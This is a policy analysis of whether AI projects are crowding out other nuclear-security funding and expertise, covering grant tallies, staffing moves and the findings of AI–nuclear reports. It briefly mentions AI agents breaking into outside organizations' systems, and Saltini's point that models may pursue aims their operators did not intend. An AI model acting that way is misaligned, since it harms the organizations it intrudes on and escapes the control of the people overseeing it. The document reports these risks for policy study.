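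Jagannathan, by contrast, considers AI the bigger threat. He points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, even as more countries acquired them, while AI agents have already broken into the systems of outside organizations. If he is right, moving effort toward AI could be sensible even if nuclear work suffered. But luck may explain some of the eighty years without nuclear use. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw American missiles on his screen and decided not to believe the warning, but another officer might have reported an attack.

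The best reply to the charge of neglect is that work on AI depends on knowledge of these other dangers. To judge whether AI would make Russian early warning more dangerous, an analyst has to know which Russian missiles are vulnerable and how quickly Moscow would have to launch them. That information comes from people who count warheads and study doctrine.

Some organizations with AI projects also still write about the older dangers. Wolfsthal, Korda and their colleague Hans Kristensen wrote the opening article of a Washington Post series on why people should worry about nuclear weapons again, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Next Nuclear Age*. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which pays for much of the new work on AI, has published Gottemoeller's warning that the United States and Russia lack major constraints on their arsenals for the first time in about 50 years.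 But publishing a warning costs very little, and a foundation could keep doing so while moving its grants to something else.

### What crowding out would require

AI crowds out other nuclear work only if the two compete for something in limited supply, such as a fixed amount of money, a small number of specialists, or time at a diplomatic conference. The nuclear field was short of money before it took up AI, so a long list of neglected dangers does not show that AI caused the neglect.

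Suppose the field receives $45 million a year, Longview's estimate, and a donor spends $5 million on AI and nuclear weapons. If the donor would otherwise have given the money to an unrelated cause, the total rises to $50 million. AI gets 10 percent, and the other work still has its $45 million. If the donor instead takes the money from existing nuclear grants, the total stays at $45 million. AI gets 11 percent, and the other work has only $40 million left. AI's share is almost the same in both cases, but the older work suffers a serious loss only in the second.

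AI projects probably draw both new money and money that would otherwise have gone to other nuclear work. The Future of Life Institute funded the Federation of American Scientists' project because of its interest in AI, so most of that grant was probably new money. Carnegie Corporation was funding nuclear research decades before it took up AI, and it might well have spent its technology grants on other nuclear questions if AI had not come up.

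Additional money can still crowd out older work if AI projects use it to hire the people who do that work. A foundation can approve a grant in a few months, but it takes years to train somebody who can negotiate an inspection. If an AI project hires one of the few people with that skill, the arms control project they leave may be unable to replace them, however much money it has. The risk is much smaller when the new staff come from outside the field, as some have at the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

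As experienced negotiators retire, those who remain become more valuable. Many of them now have no US–Russian treaty to negotiate, so a dialogue on AI may keep them in practice while taking little time from other work. But if talks on a successor to New START began, both governments would need them back at short notice. The Kremlin's spokesman expects those talks to be lengthy, meticulous work for experts.

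Diplomatic time is harder to increase than money. A treaty conference lasts a set number of days, so time spent on AI leaves delegates less time to discuss testing. The loss is small if they would only have repeated positions that everyone already knew. Rand's separate forum would free up time at the conference, but a foreign ministry with only two nuclear diplomats would have to send one of them to another meeting.

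Public statements have no such limit, because drafters can make them as long as they like. When the Nobel laureates made AI a main subject in Rome, they dropped their earlier demands on nuclear testing and missile defence. They could have kept both by adding a page to the declaration, even though the change looks like crowding out.

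## How much nuclear grant money goes to AI

In two lists of nuclear grants that Carnegie Corporation of New York published in October 2025 and January 2026, about 8 percent of the money went to grants explicitly about AI. The foundation, since renamed the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, is the best starting point because it is the field's largest private donor and both lists give an amount for every grant. Other donors' figures are less complete, and some of the best-known AI projects have no published funding figure.

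### Carnegie Corporation's two lists

The count relies on each grant's one-line description. A grant counts as AI if the grantee will study or teach AI. The table below has separate rows for grants on "emerging and disruptive technologies" in general and for a project that uses AI only as a tool.

The first list, in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025), has seven grants worth $3.21 million. One of them, the $500,000 (16 percent of the total) for the Arms Control Association and its partners to write safety recommendations, is plainly about AI. Four more grants of $500,000 each cover new technologies in general, and two concern space.

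The second list, in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026), has twenty grants worth $8.23 million. Only one, worth $400,000 or 5 percent of the total, has AI as its subject. It funds the Institute for Security and Technology's course for nuclear specialists. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding group, receives $450,000 for a simulation in which AI agents act out a crisis so researchers can test ways to calm it. The subject of that grant is escalation, and the simulation would have belonged on the list even without AI.

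| Subject of the grant | October 2025 | January 2026 | Both lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $0.50m | $0.40m | $0.90m | 8% |
| AI as a simulation tool | none | $0.45m | $0.45m | 4% |
| New technologies in general | $2.00m | none | $2.00m | 17% |
| Space | $0.71m | $0.75m | $1.46m | 13% |
| Other nuclear work | none | $6.63m | $6.63m | 58% |
| Total | $3.21m | $8.23m | $11.44m | 100% |

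Space did better than AI. Anyone who worries that a fashionable technology is eating the field's budget has a slightly stronger case against satellites.

Carnegie's October call was only for projects on new technology, so a plan for talks with North Korea could not have won. The 16 percent is therefore AI's share of a technology budget, and the January figure of 5 percent is probably a better guide to an ordinary round. The October call has more than a quarter of the weight in the combined figure of 8 percent.

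### What a one-line description leaves out

A grant can fund AI work that its short description doesn't mention. The October list describes one grant to the Federation of American Scientists as a study of new technologies and mobile launchers. The federation will analyse how well these technologies can "track and trail" missiles on land and at sea, according to its *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2025). AI is well suited to picking a truck out of thousands of satellite images, so some of that money will surely pay for work on AI, though better sensors matter too.

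If half of the money for the four general technology grants pays for work on AI, which is a guess, and the simulation doesn't count, AI's share of the money on the two lists is 17 percent. Counting the simulation and all of the money for those four grants would bring AI's total to $3.35 million, or 29 percent, but that is too high because the four projects also cover other technologies.

Much less AI work seems to be hidden in the January list. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Grants Database* has a full paragraph on each grant. Of the paragraphs on eleven of the twenty January grants, only the one on the AI course mentions AI. The others describe work such as declassifying documents on nuclear targeting or running war games about what happens after a limited nuclear strike. Broad grants are harder to judge. Princeton's $800,000 for "independent scientific and technical research" could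 pay for a lot of AI work or none.

The two lists also omit some nuclear grants. In September 2025 Carnegie gave core support to a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, for research on how AI, space systems and advanced materials are changing nuclear security. On the same day it gave the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists three years of general support. Adding such grants would raise both the AI total and the overall total, so the percentage might not change much.

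### The consortium's $10.2 million

Carnegie also organizes the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (April 2025) lists pledges of up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years, with the rest to come from Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, hoped to attract donors concerned with existential threats and new technology, as well as traditional supporters of peace work, so AI was partly a way to recruit donors. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* names space and AI as particular interests of the fund.

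The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, or more than 500 according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026), and the consortium chose twelve. Longview Philanthropy puts the awards at $5.4 million, out of more than $68 million in proposals it considered promising. Because the promising proposals far exceeded the money awarded, a grant for AI from this fund almost always means that some other nuclear project goes unfunded.

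Carnegie's January list seems to tell a different story about the same round, because it has only eight consortium grants, worth $2.99 million. The fuller list in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) accounts for the difference:

- Carnegie's list gives only its own contribution to each project. The Atlantic Council, for example, received $385,000 from Carnegie and $680,000 in all. Across the eight projects, other donors added about $1.29 million.
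- Carnegie put no money into the other four projects, which received $1.17 million. They are a Carnegie Endowment project on China, a study of how Russia might exploit a war elsewhere, a model of nuclear escalation in orbit, and the University of Pennsylvania's work on confidence-building measures.

Added together, the three sums come to $5.44 million.

The Pennsylvania project's title also doesn't mention AI, only "emerging technologies", but the university presented the project as a search for agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. Its $385,000 grant is 7 percent of the round. The AI simulation received another 8 percent, while three projects on nuclear weapons or escalation in space share a quarter of the money.

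Longview helped pay for ten of the twelve projects, and of those ten, only the Pennsylvania project was about AI. The others included a method for checking whether a satellite carries a warhead and an estimate of how much bomb material China has. These choices were much more traditional than Longview's stated focus on AI would suggest. Carnegie, the older nuclear funder, was the only member to back the AI simulation.

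Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) gave AI a less prominent place than the first call did. The first call had five subjects, one of which was emerging technologies. The second, which closed on 29 May 2026, had three, and listed AI with space and cyber under escalation and crises. The maximum grant rose from $750,000 to $1 million. The consortium expected to announce its decisions in late autumn or winter, so there are no second-round awards to count yet. About $4.8 million remains for those awards if nobody adds to the original pledge, although the Global Challenges Foundation has since joined the consortium.

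The second call also gave low priority to general advocacy campaigns and to meetings whose organizers couldn't say what would change as a result. A disarmament campaign could therefore lose out to a think tank with a plausible plan for reaching officials, even if no AI project had applied.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's accounts

Grant lists show what donors wanted to buy. Spending accounts are closer to what an organization did with its year, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative publishes a breakdown. It spent $23.2 million in 2025:

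| Programme | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | $4.85m | 21% |
| Communications and public education | $4.13m | 18% |
| Nuclear policy | $3.62m | 16% |
| Nuclear materials security | $3.21m | 14% |
| FutureSafe (AI and emerging technology) | $0.85m | 4% |
| Management, fundraising and other | $6.52m | 28% |

The two nuclear programmes together spent $6.8 million, about 30 percent of the total and eight times as much as FutureSafe. Fundraising cost nearly twice as much as FutureSafe.

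The 4 percent leaves out some of the organization's AI work. The biology budget also paid for AI projects, such as the pandemic exercise in Munich and the international forum on AI and the life sciences. The accounts don't list spending on these projects separately. If they took a fifth of the biology budget, they would have cost nearly $1 million, more than everything FutureSafe spent. The organization may therefore have spent more on AI and disease than on AI and nuclear weapons.

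FutureSafe isn't purely nuclear either, and the dialogue with Shanghai, which covers AI, fits better under nuclear policy. These accounts can't provide a single figure for the organization's AI–nuclear spending. Because they cover only one year, they also can't show whether the nuclear programmes shrank when FutureSafe started.

Any count of foundation grants can miss much of the field's funding. The organization is one of the largest in the field, and foundations supplied only 31 percent of its income in 2025. Individuals supplied 47 percent, corporations 19 percent, and governments other than the United States the remaining 3 percent. Wealthy individuals rarely publish lists of their gifts, so it is hard to tell how much, if at all, they care about AI.

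### AI donors and nuclear organizations

The Future of Life Institute's $1.5 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists is larger than all the AI funding on Carnegie's two lists combined. The institute and the federation both report this amount, the institute in *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) lists five workshop memos, including one on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The others cover military integration, biology, cyber security, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. If the $1.5 million were split equally among the five subjects, the nuclear part would be $300,000. This estimate is crude, since a project's costs don't follow its memos neatly and the military workshop probably touched on nuclear forces, but it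 is a more sensible figure for AI–nuclear work than the full $1.5 million.

The Future of Life Institute has also paid other organizations in the field for AI work. It granted the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, the control of information, and military systems (Future of Life Institute, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025). These articles are mostly not about nuclear weapons. It also granted $242,981 to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank (Future of Life Institute, *Institute for Security and Technology*). Counting that grant as nuclear funding would be unwise because the think tank works on many AI questions besides nuclear ones.

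The three grants total $2.06 million. The Future of Life Institute looks like an important nuclear funder if the grants are counted by recipient, but its nuclear funding might be $300,000 or a little more if they are counted by subject. People who disagree about whether "nuclear money" is going to AI are often counting in these two different ways.

Longview Philanthropy's support for the Institute for Security and Technology's project on AI in NC3 is nuclear funding by either count. Longview has paid for two phases of the project, but the institute gave no amount when it announced the second. Longview keeps its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund separate from its Frontier AI Fund, and the institute thanked the nuclear fund's two managers for their support, which suggests that the nuclear fund paid. If so, the project competed for money with other nuclear work rather than with AI safety groups.

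Some donors fund nuclear security groups with no reference to AI. Prospect Hill Foundation's *2024 Grants* lists $75,000 in general support for the Arms Control Association, $55,000 for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and $35,000 for the Federation of American Scientists' Nuclear Information Project, whose warhead counts much of the field relies on. The federation's AI grant from the Future of Life Institute, agreed in the same year, was more than forty times as large as the $35,000 grant. The Nuclear Information Project has other donors, including Ploughshares, so the two grants don't reflect the projects' total budgets. But the difference in size shows why the head of a nuclear organization with salaries to pay might become interested in AI.

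### Paying for journalism

Donors have also begun to pay journalists to cover AI and nuclear weapons. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The New York Times Company* describes two grants for opinion pieces. The first, in December 2023, was for a series on the dangers of nuclear weapons amid modernized arsenals and Russian threats over Ukraine, and its description doesn't mention AI. The second, in September 2025, renews the series for two years. Its list of topics begins with the link between AI and nuclear weapons, followed by undersea navigation and the effectiveness of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

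Here, AI looks like a new topic added to an existing nuclear project. Carnegie liked the series enough to continue it, and might have done so without the new topic. Some articles on AI will presumably replace articles on other subjects, but readers will also get two more years of nuclear weapons coverage.

The Outrider Foundation has gone further, funding journalists to report on AI and nuclear security. It announced a fellowship for Matthew Gault in June 2025 (Outrider Foundation, 2025), and *Joshua Keating Named Outrider AI & Nuclear Weapons Fellow at Vox* (Outrider Foundation, 2025) announced another in August. The foundation also offers money to journalists and other creators through its *Outrider AI + Nuclear Reporting Fund*. An earlier Outrider fellowship, at TIME, was for stories on nuclear security in general, so the subject of the fellowships has narrowed, at least in their titles.

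Carnegie Corporation of New York's own training grants for journalists have stayed general. Its June 2023 *Atomic Reporters* grant funded a project to teach 25 young journalists about nuclear weapons. The January 2026 list includes $300,000 for Outrider to run similar workshops, which, according to the database, should "specifically boost the media coverage of Carnegie nuclear security grantees". A donor that funds both research and efforts to get it into the news can make a subject look more popular than it is. This is a reason to be careful about using press coverage of any subject Carnegie funds, including AI, as evidence of what the field cares about.

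### Is it new money?

Some of the AI money is almost certainly additional. The clearest case is the nuclear part of the Future of Life Institute's grant to the Federation of American Scientists, which is perhaps $300,000 over 18 months.

Carnegie's $900,000 is more doubtful because it came out of an existing nuclear programme. Carnegie might have approved a larger nuclear budget because its board was interested in AI, but it has not said so in anything it has published.

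Donors other than Carnegie put about $2.45 million into the consortium's first round. Only the $385,000 for the Pennsylvania project was for work on AI, so roughly $2.07 million, or 84 percent, went to other nuclear subjects. If an interest in AI and other catastrophic risks drew some of these donors to the field, the connection may have brought in more money for traditional nuclear questions than for AI. It is very uncertain whether that interest drew them, because Longview and Founders Pledge were already giving to nuclear work before the consortium existed, PAX sapiens is a peacebuilding organization, and some contributors are listed only as "Other Funder(s)".

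Carnegie also appears to be ending support for some older work. Its database describes four of the January grants as final: Harvard's Managing the Atom project ($600,000), the National Academy of Sciences' talks with Russian experts ($350,000), the National Security Archive's study of nuclear targeting ($350,000) and the Scoville fellowship ($320,000), which places young people in the field. Together they total $1.62 million, four times the grant for the AI course on the same list. All four run for two years from December 2025.

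Carnegie may be replacing its old subjects with AI, but it is also making final grants to an African academic fellowship and a network of Middle East scholars, so it seems to be closing long-running commitments across its international work. The National Security Archive also has a separate three-year grant. Grants described as final could also be renewed, since Carnegie called its first grant to the New York Times "one-time only" and then renewed it. How Carnegie spends the money after these grants end in late 2027 will be the best evidence of whether AI is replacing the old subjects.

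None of this is large beside what the MacArthur Foundation took with it when it gave up on its nuclear goals. MacArthur had averaged about $15 million a year. To compare the two, the AI grants have to become annual figures, and the simplest assumption is that Carnegie's and the consortium's grants last two years each:

- On a strict count, Carnegie's two AI grants, the Pennsylvania project and a fifth of the Federation of American Scientists' AI grant come to about $0.8 million a year. That is 6 percent of MacArthur's former giving.
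- On a generous count, which adds the AI simulation, all four general technology grants and the rest of the federation's AI grant, the figure is about $2.9 million, or 19 percent.

Even the generous figure overstates how much of the gap AI grants have filled, because most of it is Carnegie's money and Carnegie was in the field before MacArthur left. Including Longview's grants to the Institute for Security and Technology and Outrider's fellowships would raise the figure, but the missing grants would have to total about $12 million a year to make up the difference. Longview had once planned to spend only $10 million a year on all its nuclear work.

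## Whether expertise on other nuclear dangers is being lost

AI grants have been much smaller than MacArthur's past funding, but they could still cause the field to lose scarce skills. A specialist who takes up AI may stop keeping up with an older subject without leaving the field. Few moves toward AI are known so far, and most of the people involved still work on nuclear weapons. But these cases come from press releases and job advertisements, where a junior analyst's quiet departure would not appear.

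### The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator

The Institute for Security and Technology runs this mid-career course with funding from Carnegie Corporation of New York. Carnegie's grant description starts from the premise that most nuclear experts in civil society and academia lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence, escalation and arms control. Carnegie cites no survey there, though Berghofer of the European Leadership Network, a partner in a Carnegie grant, had described much the same gap.

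The Institute for Security and Technology's AI policy course retrains nuclear specialists rather than recruiting AI specialists. According to the institute's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026), applicants should already work on deterrence, arms control, non-proliferation or a related field, typically with at least seven to ten years' experience. Participants keep their jobs. The course starts with five days in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who build AI systems, followed by monthly online seminars and group projects. The first course runs from March to December 2026.

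The Institute for Security and Technology chose its first 26 participants from more than 100 applicants. Their employers were:

| Employer | Participants |
|---|---|
| US government departments and armed forces | 14 |
| US weapons laboratories and plants | 4 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre | 2 |
| NATO and the United Nations | 2 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative and Union of Concerned Scientists | 2 |
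| University of Maine System | 1 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 1 |

Nobody came from an AI company. More surprisingly, only four of the 26 came from civil society and academia, even counting Longview, although Carnegie had faulted experts from those fields in its grant description. This is partly because the institute's first selection criterion was how close an applicant was to decisions, and a major on the Joint Staff is much closer than a professor. Training officials may well make nuclear weapons safer, but it does little for the think tanks and campaign groups that are supposed to check what those officials do.

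Some participants already knew a good deal about the subject. The institute says they include people building decision-support tools for the modernized US arsenal and people who study how AI and satellites could help monitor nuclear weapons.

Carnegie's $400,000 has to cover 25 to 30 people a year for two years, or roughly $7,000 to $8,000 each. That is too little to retrain a treaty lawyer as a machine-learning engineer, and the Institute for Security and Technology doesn't claim to do so. Its *Innovation and Catastrophic Risk* calls for "an entirely new global technical and policy community", but this course mostly teaches some new material to the existing community and takes little time from anyone's current work. The risk to older subjects would come later, if graduates made AI their main subject or left for companies that wanted their new skills.

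### Joan Rohlfing's departure

Joan Rohlfing, the former president and chief operating officer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is the most prominent person to leave a nuclear organization for an AI venture. She was on the team that created NTI's mission in 2000, and had earlier worked on nuclear policy at the Energy Department and at the US embassy in New Delhi after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. She left NTI in June 2025 to found an AI company called Triastron. NTI says only that it "builds technology to prevent nuclear war".

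NTI lost experience when Rohlfing left, but the nuclear field hardly did, because she still works on preventing nuclear war. NTI has filled both of her posts. Christine Wormuth became president as well as chief executive, and the board made Carmen MacDougall, who already worked there, chief operating officer. Ernest Moniz stepped down as chief executive in the same year, with no AI company involved, so the turnover at the top of NTI was only partly about AI.

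A president's departure is also weak evidence that technical knowledge is being lost. Rohlfing's job was to set strategy and run the organization, and boards can usually find someone else to do that. A small group would lose much more of its nuclear expertise if the only person there who could calculate how much plutonium a reactor had produced left to work on data centres, and the group probably wouldn't announce it.

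Some people have also moved the other way. Matthew Gentzel, for example, went from AI policy to Longview's nuclear fund. It is hard to say which field some younger researchers belong to. *2025 AI Policy Fellows*, a list from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes Natasha Karner, who works on AI and defence at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. She has also been a scholar in an international arms control programme and belongs to a network for people new to nuclear weapons policy, so it would make little sense to call her a loss to the nuclear field.

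### Anthropic's partnership and its job advertisements

AI companies can hire nuclear experts or work with those employed elsewhere. Anthropic started by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In April 2024, the agency's experts began testing whether Claude, the company's AI model, would give out dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

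After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate a conversation about building a nuclear weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, and the agency checked the results on hundreds of invented prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It did worse on real conversations, wrongly flagging some that were only about Middle East news. A further review of several conversations together cleared them.

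No nuclear specialist had to change employer to work on AI. The work took some of the agency's staff time, but the specialists' knowledge stayed in government, where they could go back to other work.

The arrangement may have ended in 2026. In February, Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Losing access to government experts would give an AI company more reason to hire its own.

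Anthropic was already trying to hire nuclear experts before the dispute. In July 2025 it was advertising for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, at $315,000 to $340,000 a year. It wanted someone with deep nuclear expertise and advanced machine-learning skills, which it called "a rare combination", and asked for familiarity with NNSA programmes. A year later it offered $245,000 to $285,000 for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms*, to investigate nuclear misuse of its models. The *Opportunities Board*, a job list for effective altruists, included that job under both AI safety and nuclear security.

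Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for preventing misuse of every kind, from scams to explosives, and concluded that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government". Its evidence was mostly the vacancies, which show that Anthropic wants such people but not that anyone has left a government laboratory or a think tank to join it. The OpenAI vacancy in the same article was for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, so demand for nuclear specialists may not extend far across the industry.

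Nonprofits would find the pay very hard to match. A year's salary for the research post is about the same as Carnegie's whole two-year grant to the Scoville fellowship. But few people at nonprofits would qualify for either job. The research post requires the ability to write machine-learning software, and the analyst post requires experience enforcing rules on a large online platform. Companies are more likely to recruit a physicist from a weapons laboratory than a treaty negotiator or a disarmament campaigner. If they did hire many nuclear specialists, technical work such as verification would therefore suffer first, and government might suffer more than the non-governmental field.

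### Technical work on other nuclear dangers

Several kinds of work that require scarce technical skill have continued. The Federation of American Scientists still publishes its warhead estimates. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) in London is estimating China's stocks of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. These stocks limit how many warheads China could build, so the estimate matters to anyone planning for an arms race or a treaty.

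Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) includes $300,000 for the VERTIC study, $300,000 for the University of Wisconsin to build an open model of the consequences of a nuclear war, and $400,000 for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess whether inspectors could confirm that a satellite carries a nuclear warhead. These grants are evidence that some people still have the skills for this work.

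Grants on the same list also pay to train newcomers. Dartmouth College receives $300,000 to teach new scholars to model the effects of nuclear weapons. Together, that grant and the Scoville fellowship's total 50 percent more than the grant for the AI course, though a Scoville fellow could end up working on AI. Part of Princeton's grant also goes to training. If the Scoville grant proves to be Carnegie's last, this route into the field may narrow after 2027.

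New posts outside AI are still appearing. In June 2026 the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, which is separate from the foundation and the Carnegie Endowment, was seeking a fellow to study the decline of extended deterrence, a nuclear power's promise to protect its allies. The post is part-time and lasts 12 months, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Carnegie Council and HFG Launch Nuclear Ethics and Security Fellowship* (2026). A field that depends on short, part-time posts will struggle to keep people, whatever their subject.

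All this shows that older kinds of expertise still exist and that donors still pay for some of them, but not how many people have each skill. The grant to VERTIC, for example, would look the same whether one person there could estimate China's plutonium or five could.

### What the Nuclear Scholars wrote about

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, picks a class of graduate students and young professionals each year for its Nuclear Scholars Initiative. They meet monthly for six months, and each must write a paper. *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025) contains the 2025 class's 20 papers.

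Going by their titles, three of the 20 papers (15 percent) are about AI. Andrew Fishberg wrote about AI in arms control, Ariel Phuphaphantakarn about the psychology of relying on algorithms for deterrence, and Philipp Rombach about how people imagine AI in nuclear command. This count excludes a paper on cloud manufacturing for the US weapons complex. The rest cover subjects such as India's navy, North Korea's command system, missile interceptors, and what Saudi Arabia might do if Iran acquired nuclear weapons. Eliana Johns, presumably the Federation of American Scientists analyst who helped with its AI report, wrote about nuclear threats.

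Fishberg is a doctoral student in robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who develops mapping software to help prevent proliferation. The field gained his technical skills without losing a specialist in an older subject. All three AI papers are also about nuclear weapons, so the people who wrote them are still learning about deterrence and command.

With only 20 papers, one paper on a different topic would move the share by five percentage points, and some of the other papers may discuss AI without mentioning it in the title. The bigger problem is that the sample includes only people who had already chosen nuclear policy. It leaves out a physics student who might have joined the class ten years ago but went to work on AI safety instead. If AI is drawing people away mainly before they enter the nuclear field, neither the volume nor a list of the field's current staff would show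 it. Counting applications to the programme over several years would be a better test.

### Losses that AI did not cause

The field was losing people before it had much AI work to offer them. In 2022, Toma predicted that the MacArthur Foundation's exit would cause a brain drain. The foundation spent $5.5 million of its closing grants on bringing new people and organizations into the field, and its evaluators judged the progress "mixed". Some recruits found permanent jobs, but a few grantees saw other newcomers leave early.

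The timing makes it unlikely that AI projects caused those departures. The evaluators finished their interviews in July 2024, two months before the Future of Life Institute made its grant to the Federation of American Scientists and more than a year before Carnegie made its technology grants.

If newcomers keep leaving early, there may also be few people in mid-career to replace the field's long-serving leaders and negotiators when they retire.

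Government job cuts could either add to or reduce nuclear expertise outside government. An arms control official who loses a job may join a think tank, which leaves the government with less expertise and the non-governmental field with more. If the official leaves nuclear work altogether, both lose that person's expertise.

These causes also overlap with AI. Suppose a think tank loses its MacArthur grant, and an analyst whose contract runs out takes a job at an AI company. The analyst might have stayed if the money had lasted, and might have gone to a bank if the AI job hadn't been available, but on a staff list it looks as if the analyst left because of AI.

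### What staff lists and job advertisements could show

No published figures seem to track the non-governmental nuclear workforce since 2023. The closest may be *Securing the Future* (McAllister 2026), a report on the US nuclear security workforce published by the Stimson Center and paid for by the NNSA's Office of Radiological Security. But it covers a different and much larger group, the public and private staff needed as the United States modernizes its nuclear forces and revives its civil nuclear industry. *Highlights from the 2025 ANS State of the Nuclear Workforce survey* is even less relevant, because more than two-thirds of its respondents were members of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear science and engineering.

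A useful comparison would not be difficult to make for a field this small. Many organizations list their staff online, and archived copies of those pages go back years. A researcher could take the lists of twenty organizations from 2022 and 2026, find out what happened to each person, and check who now does that person's old work. The results might fall into a few patterns:

- If a warhead analyst left and another warhead analyst took over, the organization lost some experience but kept the skill.
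- If an AI specialist took over the post, the organization probably moved resources, and the older work lost out.
- If the analyst stayed but now writes mostly about AI, the organization still has the expertise for the time being, though it may fade.
- If the post disappeared when a grant ended and no AI post replaced it, funding is a likelier explanation than AI.

The researcher would also need to compare organizations that took up AI with similar ones that didn't. If both groups had lost the same share of their verification experts, the organizations' AI projects would probably not be the main cause. But AI companies could have hired from both groups, so the researcher would have to find out where the experts went.

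Job advertisements would show what skills organizations wanted to add. A rise in advertised jobs requiring machine learning would matter less if the number requiring Russian, treaty law or knowledge of fissile material held steady. Advertisements that reappeared month after month would suggest a shortage of qualified people, and those rewritten after a few months to require AI skills would suggest that the employer had changed its priorities. Both sources would still miss a specialist who keeps the same title but spends half the week on AI, so somebody would also have to ask staff how they spend their time.

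## What the AI–nuclear projects have produced

The AI–nuclear projects have described the dangers well but have made few recommendations that an official could carry out as written. Their reports agree on most points, partly because some people contributed to several of them. Governments made their best-known promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons before these reports came out, and there is little evidence that outside groups prompted those promises.

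### Who took part

The Federation of American Scientists brought more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy to a roundtable in Washington on 10 February 2026. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the discussion. Participants had papers to read in advance by two nuclear specialists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used to work on strategic stability for the Joint Staff. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Don Bacon also gave their views. The federation then wrote five policy options, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse.

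Douglas Shaw and four colleagues at NTI interviewed 32 experts for the first FutureSafe report, published in November 2025. The experts included a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the author Cory Doctorow. At least five had ties to NTI, among them its chief executive at the time, the head of FutureSafe and an investor who helped pay for the report. Shaw and his colleagues say the result is not a consensus. They usually attribute a view to "one interviewee" or "several", so a reader can't tell whether a claim about software came from a computer scientist or an admiral.

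The other two products are shorter. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) is a brief based mostly on published sources. Saltini, a former fellow of the European Leadership Network, first wrote it for an EU seminar. The Institute for Security and Technology summarized its April 2025 workshop on AI in NC3 in three takeaways. It did not name the participants when it announced the next phase that December.

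### Which uses of AI are dangerous

Saltini lists four weaknesses of current AI models: they make things up, nobody can fully explain their answers, attackers can tamper with them, and they may pursue aims their operators did not intend. Like the Center for a New American Security, she thinks the danger also depends on the role people keep and whether there is a backup. Her rule is that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences.

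Long's paper for the federation is more precise because it goes through the command system function by function. He puts predicting which parts need maintenance at the safe end. Advising the president is harder to place, and he breaks it into small steps. US presidents already have a binder of nuclear options, known as the Black Book. An aide could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then let software predict what the president is looking for, and finally let it recommend an attack plan. Each step may seem reasonable but probably adds risk.

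The dangerous end of Long's range includes software that redesigns an attack while it is under way, for instance by sending a second missile after the first fails. He also imagines a leader who trusts neither a successor nor his generals and trains an AI to make decisions as he would once he is dead. The Soviet Union built a cruder, semi-automated system called Perimetr, which could enable a launch without further orders once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met.

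The experts disagree about using AI in early warning. Long thinks the added risk of an AI false alarm is modest, because the existing American system is already heavily automated. Some people at the roundtable worried that using AI to combine warning data could make an accidental error more likely, and Lin's example of the 1979 training tape supports that worry. NTI's interviewees often saw early warning as an opportunity for AI, and the report suggests having several different models vote on whether an attack is real. But voting would not have helped in 1979 if every model had received data from the same tape. Because nobody has ever launched a large nuclear attack, engineers would need invented data to train the models, and one interviewee urged great care with it.

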